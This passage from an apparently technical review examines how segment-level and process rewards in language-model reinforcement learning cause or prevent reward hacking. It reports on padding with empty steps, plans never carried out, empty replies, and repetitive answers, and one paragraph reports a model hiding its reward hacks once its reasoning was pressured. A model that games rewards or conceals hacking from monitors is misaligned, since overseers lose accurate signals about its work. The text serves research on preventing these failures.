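Yin and colleagues tested their policies on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language-model judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers. The table gives results for Phi3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
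|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,473 | 18.89 | 14.41 |
| One score per answer | 2,164 | 27.05 | 29.07 |
| Per sentence | 2,626 | 25.56 | 32.92 |
| Per token | 1,940 | 27.82 | 26.46 |
| Per segment | 2,257 | 31.05 | 34.53 |
| Whole-answer reward model applied to segments | 691 | 14.39 | 6.46 |
| Segment reward model, averaged into one score | 2,079 | 27.15 | 28.20 |

Rewarding every token gave shorter answers than a single score, while rewarding every sentence gave the longest answers, so length doesn't simply rise with the number of rewards. Sentence rewards had a higher raw win rate than the single score, but not after controlling for length, which suggests that their advantage came from length. A "sentence" in this experiment could end at a comma, a colon or a line break. The policy could in principle earn more rewards by adding these, but Yin and colleagues did not report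 how many segments its answers contained.

Scoring each segment with a reward model trained on whole answers made the policy worse than before training and shortened its answers by more than half. Yin and colleagues conclude that segment rewards need a reward model trained on segments, but they do not explain the short answers. One likely cause is that the whole-answer model gives unfinished text low scores, so each extra segment lowers the total reward and the policy learns to stop early. Printing the segment scores would have tested this.

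In the last row of the table, the segment reward model gives a single score, and the results are close to those of the ordinary whole-answer reward. Most of the improvement therefore came from delivering the scores segment by segment. But this change also replaced the average with the sum, so the 9 per cent increase in length, from 2,079 to 2,257 characters, could come from either the segment-by-segment delivery or the summing.

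### Small changes to the method

Yin and colleagues also changed the normaliser and the way they spread each score over its tokens. These tests used the same base model.

| Version | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2,257 | 31.05 |
| No normalisation | 2,446 | 19.64 |
| Mean and standard deviation of all segments | 2,420 | 17.34 |
| Mean and standard deviation of final segments | 2,551 | 20.30 |
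| Segment score on one token, zero on the rest | 2,666 | 25.98 |
| Full segment score repeated on every token | 1,795 | 26.34 |

All three simpler normalisers lengthened answers and gave lower length-controlled win rates than training with one score per answer. The method therefore needs the position-aware normaliser to succeed.

The stopping condition can explain why using the mean of all segments lengthened answers. If later segments usually score above that mean, they receive positive rewards when the policy could end the answer. This explanation does not fit the result for the mean of the final segments, which should remove that bonus but gave the longest answers of the three. Yin and colleagues attribute the poor results to the link between a segment's position and its score, but do not test what caused the extra length.

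When Yin and colleagues examined the versions that spread the scores differently, they found that long outputs during training usually contained a few segments with very negative scores. Repeating a score on every token multiplies it by the segment's length, so a score of −2 on a ten-token segment lowers the total reward by 20. This could well explain the short answers in that version. Yin and colleagues also think that surrounding the negative score with zeros dilutes it, which would explain the long answers in the other version. That explanation is weaker, because putting a score on one token gives the same total as dividing it evenly, so the difference must come from how PPO assigns credit within and across segments. They observed the negative scores but did not test whether removing or limiting them changed the length.

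The version with zeros also won 39.1 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, against 34.0 per cent for the full method. It wrote longer answers there too, and Yin and colleagues report only raw win rates, so its lead could reflect the judge's preference for length.

### Did segment rewards avoid length hacking?

Yin and colleagues write that their approach improves training while "not suffering from length hacking". They base this claim on Phi3-mini, for which training with segment rewards produced answers only 4 per cent longer on AlpacaEval 2.0, and 5 per cent shorter on Arena-Hard, than training with one score per answer. Their other two base models provide a further test. Each cell below gives the average answer length in characters on AlpacaEval 2.0, followed by the length-controlled win rate.

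| Base model | Before training | One score per answer | Per token | Per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3.1-mini | 1,271 (14.93%) | 1,542 (19.39%) | 1,687 (22.48%) | 1,795 (26.19%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,221 (16.31%) | 2,218 (21.20%) | 1,744 (23.84%) | 2,264 (25.11%) |

Segment rewards sometimes lengthen answers, by an amount that depends on the model and the prompts. Phi3.1-mini's answers were 16 per cent longer with segment rewards than with one score per answer. Llama-3-8B's were only 2 per cent longer on AlpacaEval 2.0 but 20 per cent longer on Arena-Hard, where they averaged 616 tokens instead of 513.

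Length probably doesn't explain all of the quality gains, since the length-controlled win rate rose by about 4, 7 and 4 percentage points for the three models. But comparing against one score per answer is a weak test of whether segment rewards lengthen answers, because whole-answer reward models often give long answers higher scores too. Training with one lengthened Llama-3-8B's answers by 82 per cent. Training also capped outputs at 1,024 tokens, which limits how much growth the experiment could reveal. The paper does not report variation between repeated runs, so small differences such as 2 or 4 per cent may be noise.

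One example suggests why the segment scores did not encourage simple repetition. In an answer about earthquakes that repeated the same sentence several times, the segment reward model gave the repeats consistently low scores, while the token-level model still gave high scores to some of their tokens. The segment model could do this because its input includes the text before each segment. A single example doesn't establish how reliably the segment model detects padding, especially when the policy rewords the repeated sentence.

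### Later methods

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea with whole sentences. A sentence's score is the change in the reward model's output between the start and end of the sentence. A second part of the reward model gives each sentence a weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. The formulas for training the reward model and the policy both use the weighted sum of the sentence scores, which avoids the mismatch between average and sum.

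A language-model judge preferred Qiu and colleagues' policy to one trained with a whole-answer reward in 58.5 per cent of comparisons, but in only 51.4 per cent after length control, so most of the advantage seems to have come from longer answers. Against a policy trained with token rewards, the win rate rose from 53.4 to 62.8 per cent after length control, which suggests that the token-trained policy wrote longer answers. Both inferences rest on the length adjustment alone, because Qiu and colleagues report no lengths. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, found that token rewards gave shorter answers than segment rewards for all three of their models.

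Qiu and colleagues also used a whole-answer reward model to reward each sentence, and the resulting policy lost to their main one in 76.5 per cent of comparisons. Each sentence's reward was the change in score after it was added, so the rewards add up to the finished answer's score minus the prompt's score, however many sentences the answer has. A per-sentence bonus or penalty therefore cannot explain the failure. They blame errors in scoring incomplete answers, which may also have harmed the policy in a similar test by Yin and colleagues.

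Their results on plain averaging, the rule that Yin and colleagues used, are mixed. With a special marker after each sentence, a policy trained on averaged scores won only 40.1 per cent of comparisons with their main policy. Without the marker, averaging beat the whole-answer reward in 57.6 per cent of raw comparisons, but in 49.8 per cent after length control. These tests only partly replicate Yin and colleagues' work, because they used sentences as segments, a different training algorithm and no position-aware normaliser.

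*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary reward model and divides its final score among segments. It measures how adding a segment to different combinations of the others changes the score, with blanks in place of the missing text. Each segment's share, called its Shapley value, is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the segments. Suppose segment A scores 2 alone, segment B scores 1 alone, and together they score 5. A contributes 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its share is 3. B contributes 1 or 3, so its share is 2, and the two shares add up to the full score of 5.

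The total reward is then

α × (sum of segment shares) + (1 − α) × final score − KL penalty

where α is between 0 and 1. Because the shares add up to the final score, changing α moves the reward earlier or later without changing its total. An extra segment raises the total only if it raises the final score by more than its KL cost, so the method adds no new length incentive. It does keep any preference for long answers that the reward model already has.

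In tests with PPO, language-model judges preferred the resulting policy to one trained on the final score alone in 61.2 per cent of comparisons on summaries and 56.3 per cent on general requests. Cao and colleagues don't report output lengths for these tests, so the effect on length remains untested. The method also depends on the reward model giving sensible scores to text with gaps, although it was trained only on complete answers.

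## What do models learn when their reasoning steps are scored as well as their answers?

With human preferences, it is hard to tell whether a longer answer is better or just padded, because the only measure of quality is another judgment. In mathematics, a program can check the answer, so if the step scores rise while accuracy falls, the policy must be exploiting the scorer. In the experiments below, a process reward model scores the steps, and the final score is a correctness check unless stated otherwise.

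### High scores for empty steps

Gao and colleagues gave the first detailed diagnosis. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO. In these runs, a correct answer earned 5 points instead of the 1 point it earns in the basic formula, and each reasoning step earned its process score, which was at most 1. The process reward model was trained on hard labels, which marked a step as correct if any of eight continuations by a larger model reached the right answer.

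After one pass through the training questions, the policy trained with step scores solved 11.16 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, down from 24.90 per cent before training. A policy trained for five passes on the correctness check alone solved 30.58 per cent. Accuracy with step scores fell further later, so Gao and colleagues report the first pass. Over the same period, outputs grew much longer and contained many more steps.

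One output responds to a question about the tenth term of a number sequence. Its first steps are "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". Each scored between 0.93 and 0.98, although none contains mathematics. Near the end, the steps shrink to an emoji and the single words "ready" and "nothing", which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. No step can score above 1, so the output's return of 146.42 means it had more than 140 steps.

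The process reward model scored the last steps far below the first ones, but this didn't help because even a score of 0.12 adds to the sum. The near-maximum scores it gave the opening steps are a separate problem, and the labelling rule may be partly responsible for them. A step that only announces a plan leaves the problem as solvable as before, so at least one of eight continuations will often succeed.

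The useless pattern seems to have become the policy's most probable output. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every position, usually gives more accurate answers than sampling tokens at random. It was 3.5 points more accurate for the policy trained on the check alone, but less accurate for the policy trained with step scores, at 11.16 per cent against 14.68 for random sampling.

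Rescaling the step scores to a standard mean and spread only delayed the failure. Accuracy fell from 29.66 per cent after two passes to 12.36 per cent after five.

Adding a learned score for the whole solution instead gave 30.57 per cent, with output lengths similar to those from the check alone. Each output receives this score only once, so padding it with extra steps cannot earn the score again.

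### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the step rewards. Both limit the total that an output can collect. Write sₖ for the process score of step k and K for the number of steps. The first change, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from every score and replaces any positive result with zero:

rₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0)

With a suitable threshold, most steps receive zero reward and only poor steps receive a negative one. The model can no longer increase its reward by adding good steps, but it can still avoid penalties by leaving out risky ones.

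The second change, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score:

rₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1

The second-to-last step earns its full score and the last step earns zero, since the correctness check already covers it. When the rewards are added up, every score except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (sₖ₋₂ − sₖ₋₁) + sₖ₋₁ = s₁, with k = K

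The total is therefore the first step's score, regardless of the output's length. By the same cancellation, the return from any later step except the last is that step's own score plus the final score. The last step receives only the final score.

The table applies each rule to a hypothetical five-step solution whose third step is poor, using a threshold of 0.7. It shows the return from each step onward, excluding the final score and the KL penalty. The last column applies Clip, then Delta.

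| Step | Score | Plain sum | Clip | Delta | Clip and Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.7 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the plain sum, the poor third step has a higher return than the good fourth one simply because it comes earlier. Clip alone penalizes the first two steps for the error that follows them, and only the combination singles out the poor step.

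The Delta column also shows an incentive to prolong the output, which is easy to miss because the total is fixed. The return from a step that ends the output is the final score alone, while the return from a step that leads to another also includes that step's own score. The policy would therefore still gain by continuing past the point where a correct solution could stop. Clip removes this gain because a clipped score is never above zero. Gao and colleagues do not discuss this incentive or report output lengths for policies trained with Clip or Delta, so whether it matters in practice is unknown.

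Both changes kept training stable for all five passes. These are the accuracies on MATH for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Greedy decoding (%) | Random sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness check alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Check and Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Check and Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Check, Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Clipping and differencing the step scores clearly prevents the collapse, but adding these scores to the correctness check improves accuracy only slightly over the check alone. The best greedy result is 0.86 points higher, or about 43 of the 5,000 test problems. On five other Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding the scores changed greedy accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.68 points and raised sampled accuracy by 0.41 to 1.84 points. The paper does not report repeated runs, but a gain in sampled accuracy on all five models is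 unlikely to be chance.

### Padding a correct solution

Gao and colleagues also padded a finished solution themselves and measured how its return changed. In their example, Tom has 220 baseball cards, wants to keep at least half, and must split the rest evenly among five brothers. The model correctly answers 110. They added empty steps such as "Step done." to the end of the solution, repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the last sentence.

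When a solution was padded with empty steps or a repeated middle step, plain step scores gave it a much higher return than the original. Clip and Delta both kept the return bounded in these cases, and with Clip the return fell further as the padding grew.

Length normalisation, one of two older remedies in the test, divides every step score by the number of steps, so the output receives the average step score. Repeating a sentence that scores above the rest raises that average, so the method favoured the padded solution once the last sentence had been repeated enough times.

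The length penalty failed with all three kinds of padding. Gao and colleagues describe it as constant per step, but their formula subtracts k × c from step k, so the penalty grows with each step. If each padded step scored 0.9 and c were 0.01, padding would increase the total reward until about step 90. With a constant penalty of 0.01, padding would always increase it. A larger c would stop the padding sooner, but it would also penalize necessary later steps more.

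The test compares total returns on solutions that people constructed. It identifies rewards that a policy could exploit, but it doesn't establish that a policy would learn to exploit them during training. Gao and colleagues report no training runs with either older remedy.

*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) limits credit in another way. Its process reward model only has to find the first incorrect step, and the policy earns credit for the text before it. Rewarding everything up to the error could still inflate the number of steps, presumably because correct but needless steps lengthen the rewarded part. The researchers therefore also withheld credit from the last stretch before the error, and they report that this reduced this reward hacking.

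### Counting only the worst step

When developers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they usually rank each solution by its lowest step score, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the step scores instead. PURE, the method in *Stop Summation*, uses the lowest score in training too.

Suppose step w has the lowest score in an output. Every step up to and including w gets that score as its return, and every later step gets zero. The reasoning is that the earlier steps led to w, while the later ones had no influence on it. The return can't exceed the highest possible step score, so it no longer grows with the number of steps.

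PURE's researchers implement this by rescaling the scores and leaving the rest of the training code alone:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

The fraction is a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The minus sign gives the lowest score the largest weight, and the temperature T controls how strongly the weights favor low scores. As T approaches zero, the lowest-scoring step keeps its full score and the others drop to zero, so the sum of the rescaled scores approaches the minimum score.

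*Stop Summation* illustrates the difference with a real nine-step answer to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with several errors. The paper's illustration uses a temperature of 1, while the last column applies its training temperature of 0.1 to the same scores. All returns leave out the baseline and the KL penalty.

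| Step | Purpose | Score | Return, sum | Return, T = 1 | Return, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 | Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 | Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
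| 8 | Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 | Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The sum rule strongly encourages the planning steps and discourages all six solving steps, including the two that scored well. The minimum rule discourages the whole output. At a temperature of 1, it discourages the first wrong step most, which is the advantage the researchers emphasise. At 0.1, the temperature used in training, it discourages the steps before the error as much as the error itself, so it is much less precise about where the mistake was. Even so, in a test on Qwen2.5-7B, a temperature of 0.1 gave a higher average accuracy (45.6 per cent) than 1 or 0.01 (both 42.8 per cent).

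The researchers trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using 64 problems per update and eight attempts at each. Summing the step scores made training collapse at update 25, after only 1,600 problems. This happened both with step scores alone and when correctness checks were added for a tenth of the problems. By update 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to around 30 per cent. Runs with the minimum rule were still stable after 200 updates.

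Summing the step rewards failed even with a better scorer. Gao and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer trained on automatic labels. PURE's scorer had 7 billion parameters and learned from human labels. Its average on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, was higher than any the benchmark's creators had reported. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare how quickly they failed, but both suggest that accuracy at finding errors is not enough to prevent failure when every additional step can earn reward.

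### Three distortions and their causes

PURE reports three types of reward hacking. In the first, the policy plans a solution but never carries it out. When asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, one model wrote seven numbered steps about which identities to use. The last step was to add the results to get the final value, but the model never gave that value, which is 12.

This happens because the scorer gives planning steps high scores, since a sensible plan contains no error, and summing the scores then widens the gap between planning and solving, as in the table above. The minimum rule removed this behaviour. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, agrees that summing is a primary cause of reward hacking with process reward models. It also warns that rewards can teach a model to imitate the surface of careful reasoning, for example by inserting transition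 words. The PURE paper adds that learning a high-scoring pattern is not always bad, since habits such as checking one's work can improve reasoning.

The second distortion, writing the whole solution as a single step, came from the baseline. In one version, the researchers subtracted the other attempts' average reward per step once for every step in the output. Suppose that average is 0.1 and an output's rewards total 0.5. The output's advantage is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 if it is written as one step, but 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 if the same text is split into ten.

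The process reward model recognised steps by the blank lines between them, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. In one example, the policy had to find the median to the base of a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. It wrote a long solution without blank lines and arrived at √545, about 23.3, instead of 30. The mistake came early, when it placed the corners so that one of the sides of 34 had a length of 32. Because the whole solution counted as one step, the process reward model could give it only one score. PURE avoids the problem by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum output length, so the number of steps no longer matters.

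In the third distortion, the policy stops attempting the problem and replies with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The process reward model scores each step without the text that follows, so its input doesn't show that the output ends after "Thank you.", and the words contain no error. The minimum rule probably makes this worse, because a reply with one harmless step has no weaker step to lower its score.

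This was the most common failure when PURE used step scores alone, and it eventually happened in every such run. In the plotted run, it began at update 270. The combined step score kept rising while answer correctness, which the researchers recorded but did not use in training, fell sharply. They consider this failure inevitable with scorers of this kind. They suggest instead using a language model that writes out its assessment, but did not test one.

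*Stop Summation* calls summing step rewards the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. That explanation fits the first distortion and the early collapse, but the other two distortions have separate causes, and the third appeared even under the minimum rule. Although both scorers rated steps for correctness, Gao and colleagues' policy padded its solutions with extra steps, while PURE's eventually wrote almost nothing.

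### Answer checks on a tenth of the problems

Adding correctness checks to 800 of the 8,000 problems, chosen at random, prevented the empty replies. A correct answer on those problems earned 1 point on top of the step scores. The policy can't easily distinguish these problems from the rest, so an empty reply to any problem risks losing the point. Training was then about as stable as with correctness checks alone.

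The table shows the average accuracy over five sets of competition-level problems.

| Model | Before training (%) | Step scores only (%) | Checks only (%) | Step scores, checks on a tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Combining step scores with checks did best on all three models, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average of 53.3 depends heavily on one small test. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, the combination scored 82.5 per cent and the other two methods scored 60.0 each, a difference of nine problems. On the other four tests, the model averaged 45.4 with step scores only, 45.3 with checks only and 46.0 with both. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are more convincing, because the combination beat checks alone by 4.0 to 5.2 points on four of the five tests and tied on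 the fifth.

These figures also come from the best checkpoint saved during each run. With step scores alone, that checkpoint dates from before the policy stopped attempting the problems. A developer without answers to check against would need some other way to know when to stop training.

With step scores, the policy needed about 30 per cent as many updates as with checks alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. This figure leaves out the compute needed to run a 7-billion-parameter scorer on every output and the work of collecting the human labels that trained it. The combined method used a tenth as many answers, so the saving matters most where answers are scarce.

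The minimum rule also worked with other ways of computing the advantage, including those of PPO and GRPO. All performed similarly for the first 150 updates.

### Correct answers that repeat themselves

Training could still fail even with correctness checks, as it did when the researchers doubled the step rewards for Qwen2.5-7B. Up to update 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, but this did no harm. At update 361, some outputs that the check marked as correct were highly repetitive or reached the 8,192-token limit. Training had collapsed by update 365, and length and repetition kept rising in both correct and wrong outputs until update 380.

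The researchers conclude that these repetitive correct answers caused the collapse, because rewarding each one reinforced the repetition as well as the solution. Neither reward discouraged repetition, since the check covers only the answer and repeating a sound step doesn't lower the minimum score. The process reward model might have been able to detect the repetition, but its training data contained no repetitive text.

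*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on dense rewards often repeat early steps that earn partial credit. Its reward for one worked problem gives 1 for the exact answer, 0.6 for a known near miss and the process score otherwise. It then subtracts 0.3 if the scorer flags the reasoning as repetitive, but only when the output doesn't reach the exact answer, so a correct solution that repeats itself still earns the full 1.

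PURE's researchers tried scoring correct answers as wrong, 0 instead of 1, when the output repeated too much text verbatim. Training still collapsed. The policy had learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the check for verbatim repetition could not detect. This fits their explanation, but the experiment does not establish that repetition caused the collapse, because they never removed the repetition.

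Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can have a similar effect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an analysis from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) of a small training run that applied such pressure and was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common, and the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure changed what the model wrote without reducing the hacking.

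## Does it matter whether the two rewards are normalised together or separately?

A developer with two rewards can add them and normalise the total, or normalise each one and then add the results. GRPO compares each output with the other outputs for the same prompt, so this choice can determine whether training reinforces a wrong answer. Separate normalisation has usually given higher accuracy, but part of the gain in the best-documented case came from leaving wrong answers out of the quality comparison.

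### What a group average does to a mixed reward

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one problem. Answers A and B are correct, and C and D are wrong. A judge scores their reasoning at 1.0, 0.5, 1.0 and 0. The last four columns show each answer's advantage under different rules.

| Answer | Correctness | Quality | Quality alone | Sum, normalised together | Product, normalised together | Separate, quality among correct answers only |
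|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.51 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.90 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.51 | −1.52 | −0.90 | −1 |

The mean quality score is 0.625, so training on quality alone reinforces the incorrect answer C and discourages the correct answer B. Adding correctness makes the advantage positive for every correct answer and negative for every incorrect one here, but C's advantage would become positive again if quality had more than 1.33 times the weight of correctness.

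The last column normalises correctness over all four answers, which gives 1, 1, −1 and −1. It then normalises quality over A and B only, which gives 1 and −1. The sums are 2, 0, −1 and −1, so a wrong answer gets no credit for reasoning that the judge scored highly. B is correct, but its sum of 0 means it is neither reinforced nor discouraged.

Normalising a total also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). It gives the same advantages if the better answer earns both. If each reward is normalised separately before they are added, the advantages stay the same in the first case but become −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. The GDPO method does this and then rescales the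 results across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

Agent developers still use both methods. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) normalises outcome and step rewards separately, while *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) combines them before normalising.

### Paying the second reward only for correct answers

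Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO with two rewards given at the end of the output, a correctness check and a reward of 1 for any output of at most 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 updates while its correctness fell. On a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many outputs exceeded the limit.

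Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. Without this condition, a short wrong answer gets the same total reward as a long correct one when the two rewards have equal weights.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Outputs over 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| Normalised together | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| Normalised separately | 53.1 | 0.2 |
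| Normalised together, with gate | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| Normalised separately, with gate | 57.7 | 12.3 |

Only the version with both the gate and separate normalisation beat the model's original accuracy. The gate also allowed more long outputs, which is reasonable if hard problems need them. On MATH, an easier set, all four trained versions were within a point of each other.

### Ranking quality among correct answers

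*PAPO* (Tan, Yu et al., 2026) uses the rule in the last column of the four-answer example. A language-model judge reads the problem, a reference solution and the policy's answer, then scores the reasoning 1 if it is completely correct, 0.5 if it has omissions or minor errors, and 0 if it has fatal errors. The paper calls this a process reward, but the judge scores each answer as a whole, not each segment. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how to combine two rewards, but it does not test a sum of segment rewards.

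The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. The table shows the best accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, at any point during training.

| Reward | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.3 |
| Quality only | 44.0 |
| Correctness × quality, normalised together | 46.7 |
| Separate, with wrong answers counted as zero quality | 49.6 |
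| Separate, quality among correct answers only | 51.3 |

Training on the quality score alone raised accuracy to 44.0 per cent over the first 300 updates. Accuracy then stopped improving, and outputs became far longer because wordier answers earned higher scores. After update 600, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 per cent within 100 updates, and the quality score later reached its maximum of 1.0. Outputs eventually averaged about 6,500 tokens.

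Tan and colleagues think group normalisation drove this collapse. When the judge scores a long wrong answer above the rest of its group, that answer gets a positive advantage and the policy writes more like it. One problem was to find all positive integers n for which n² + 1 divides n! + 1. In three separate attempts, the collapsed model began sensibly, then switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors, solved it neatly and gave that exercise's answer, 2, instead of the correct answer, 1.

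With separate normalisation, outputs also grew, to about 4,600 tokens on OlympiadBench, but accuracy rose too. This was the most accurate method here, and probably also much wordier than the multiplied reward, which produced outputs of at most about 1,700 tokens during training. Some of the extra text was useful checking. On problems that both models solved, the model trained with separate normalisation included an explicit verification step in 47.7 per cent of its answers, compared with 22.7 per cent for the model trained on correctness alone.

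A control experiment suggests that length alone did not produce the gain. When the researchers replaced the quality score with output length and still compared only correct answers, accuracy peaked at 47.0 per cent and ended at 40.5 per cent. When they compared length across all answers, accuracy ended at 1.7 per cent. In the matching run with real quality scores, it ended at 49.7 per cent.

The main result also held up across models. Average accuracy improved for all five that the researchers tried, with three training runs each.

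### When every answer is correct

The main reason to add a quality score is that correctness gives the policy no learning signal once every attempt succeeds. In Tan and colleagues' correctness-only run, the share of outputs with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 per cent. This share includes groups in which every attempt failed, but it rose as the policy improved. Accuracy peaked at update 750 and then declined. Adding the separately normalised quality score kept the share of zero-advantage outputs at about 44 per cent.

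Tan and colleagues' formulas do not support their claim that this vanishing signal also explains why multiplying the rewards helped so little. When all the answers are correct, the product equals the quality score, and normalising it gives the same advantages as their own method. The two methods differ only in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. In the four-answer example, the product separates A from B by 1.21, while separate normalisation separates them by 2. The extra 4.6 points of accuracy must therefore come from mixed groups or from details of the implementation.

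Another response is to discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, as the algorithm DAPO does (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). This avoids uninformative updates, but it cannot teach the policy to prefer better reasoning. Adding Tan and colleagues' quality term to DAPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on OlympiadBench from 55.0 to 61.1 per cent.

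### Shifting segment scores by the outcome

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, apply separate normalisation to real segment rewards. Their method cuts each output at up to five points where the next token was hardest to predict, at least ten tokens apart. A process reward model scores each of the resulting segments between 0 and 1. Every token in a segment then gets the advantage

(segment score − 0.5) / 0.289 + (final score − group mean)

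The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The final score is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, before a length penalty.

If half the group is correct, the second term is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A segment that scores 0.8 then gets 2.04 in a correct answer and 0.04 in a wrong one, while a segment that scores 0.3 gets 0.31 and −1.69. This offers less protection than comparing quality only among correct answers. If only one of eight attempts is correct, the second term for a wrong answer is just −0.25, so a segment that scores 0.8 in a wrong answer still gets 0.79.

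The design does limit one incentive to write more. Each token gets credit for its own segment but not for later ones, and an output has at most six segments, so extra steps cannot add to the credit of earlier text.

Ding and colleagues adopted the second term after the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on process rewards alone shrank to short, meaningless strings. They attribute this to what they call premature collapse, in which penalties on early tokens can outweigh the reward for a good later step. For example, if 20 early tokens have an average advantage of −0.1 and the next token has an advantage of 1.5, the early tokens' total of −2 outweighs the 1.5, and training makes the whole passage less likely. The good later step can then disappear because the policy seldom reaches it.

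This argument is plausible but incomplete, as the researchers acknowledge. The derivation assumes that updates to different tokens barely interact and have similar sizes. It also shows only that one particular opening becomes less likely. The policy could replace that opening with another of the same length, and the derivation doesn't explain why the replacement would be shorter.

The accuracy gains were modest. On 500 MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 61.2 per cent with GRPO and 64.4 with the new method. Adding the average segment score to the final score gave 64.0, two problems fewer than the new method. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.8 with GRPO, 72.0 with the new method and 71.0 with the added scores.

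Replacing the fixed constants with the current group's mean and standard deviation gave almost the same best accuracy, 64.0 per cent, but accuracy fell to nearly zero from the sixth pass through the data. Ding and colleagues suggest that once most steps are good, a necessary step that scores slightly lower becomes an outlier and gets a very large penalty. Fixed constants prevent this because they do not shrink as the scores bunch together. Yin and colleagues' position-aware normaliser also used statistics from outside the current group.

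Ding and colleagues do not report output lengths. For any answer longer than 1,024 tokens, they also subtracted its length divided by 1,024 from the final score, so a correct answer of 1,500 tokens scored about −0.46. A penalty that strong would hide most of the method's own effect on length.

### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

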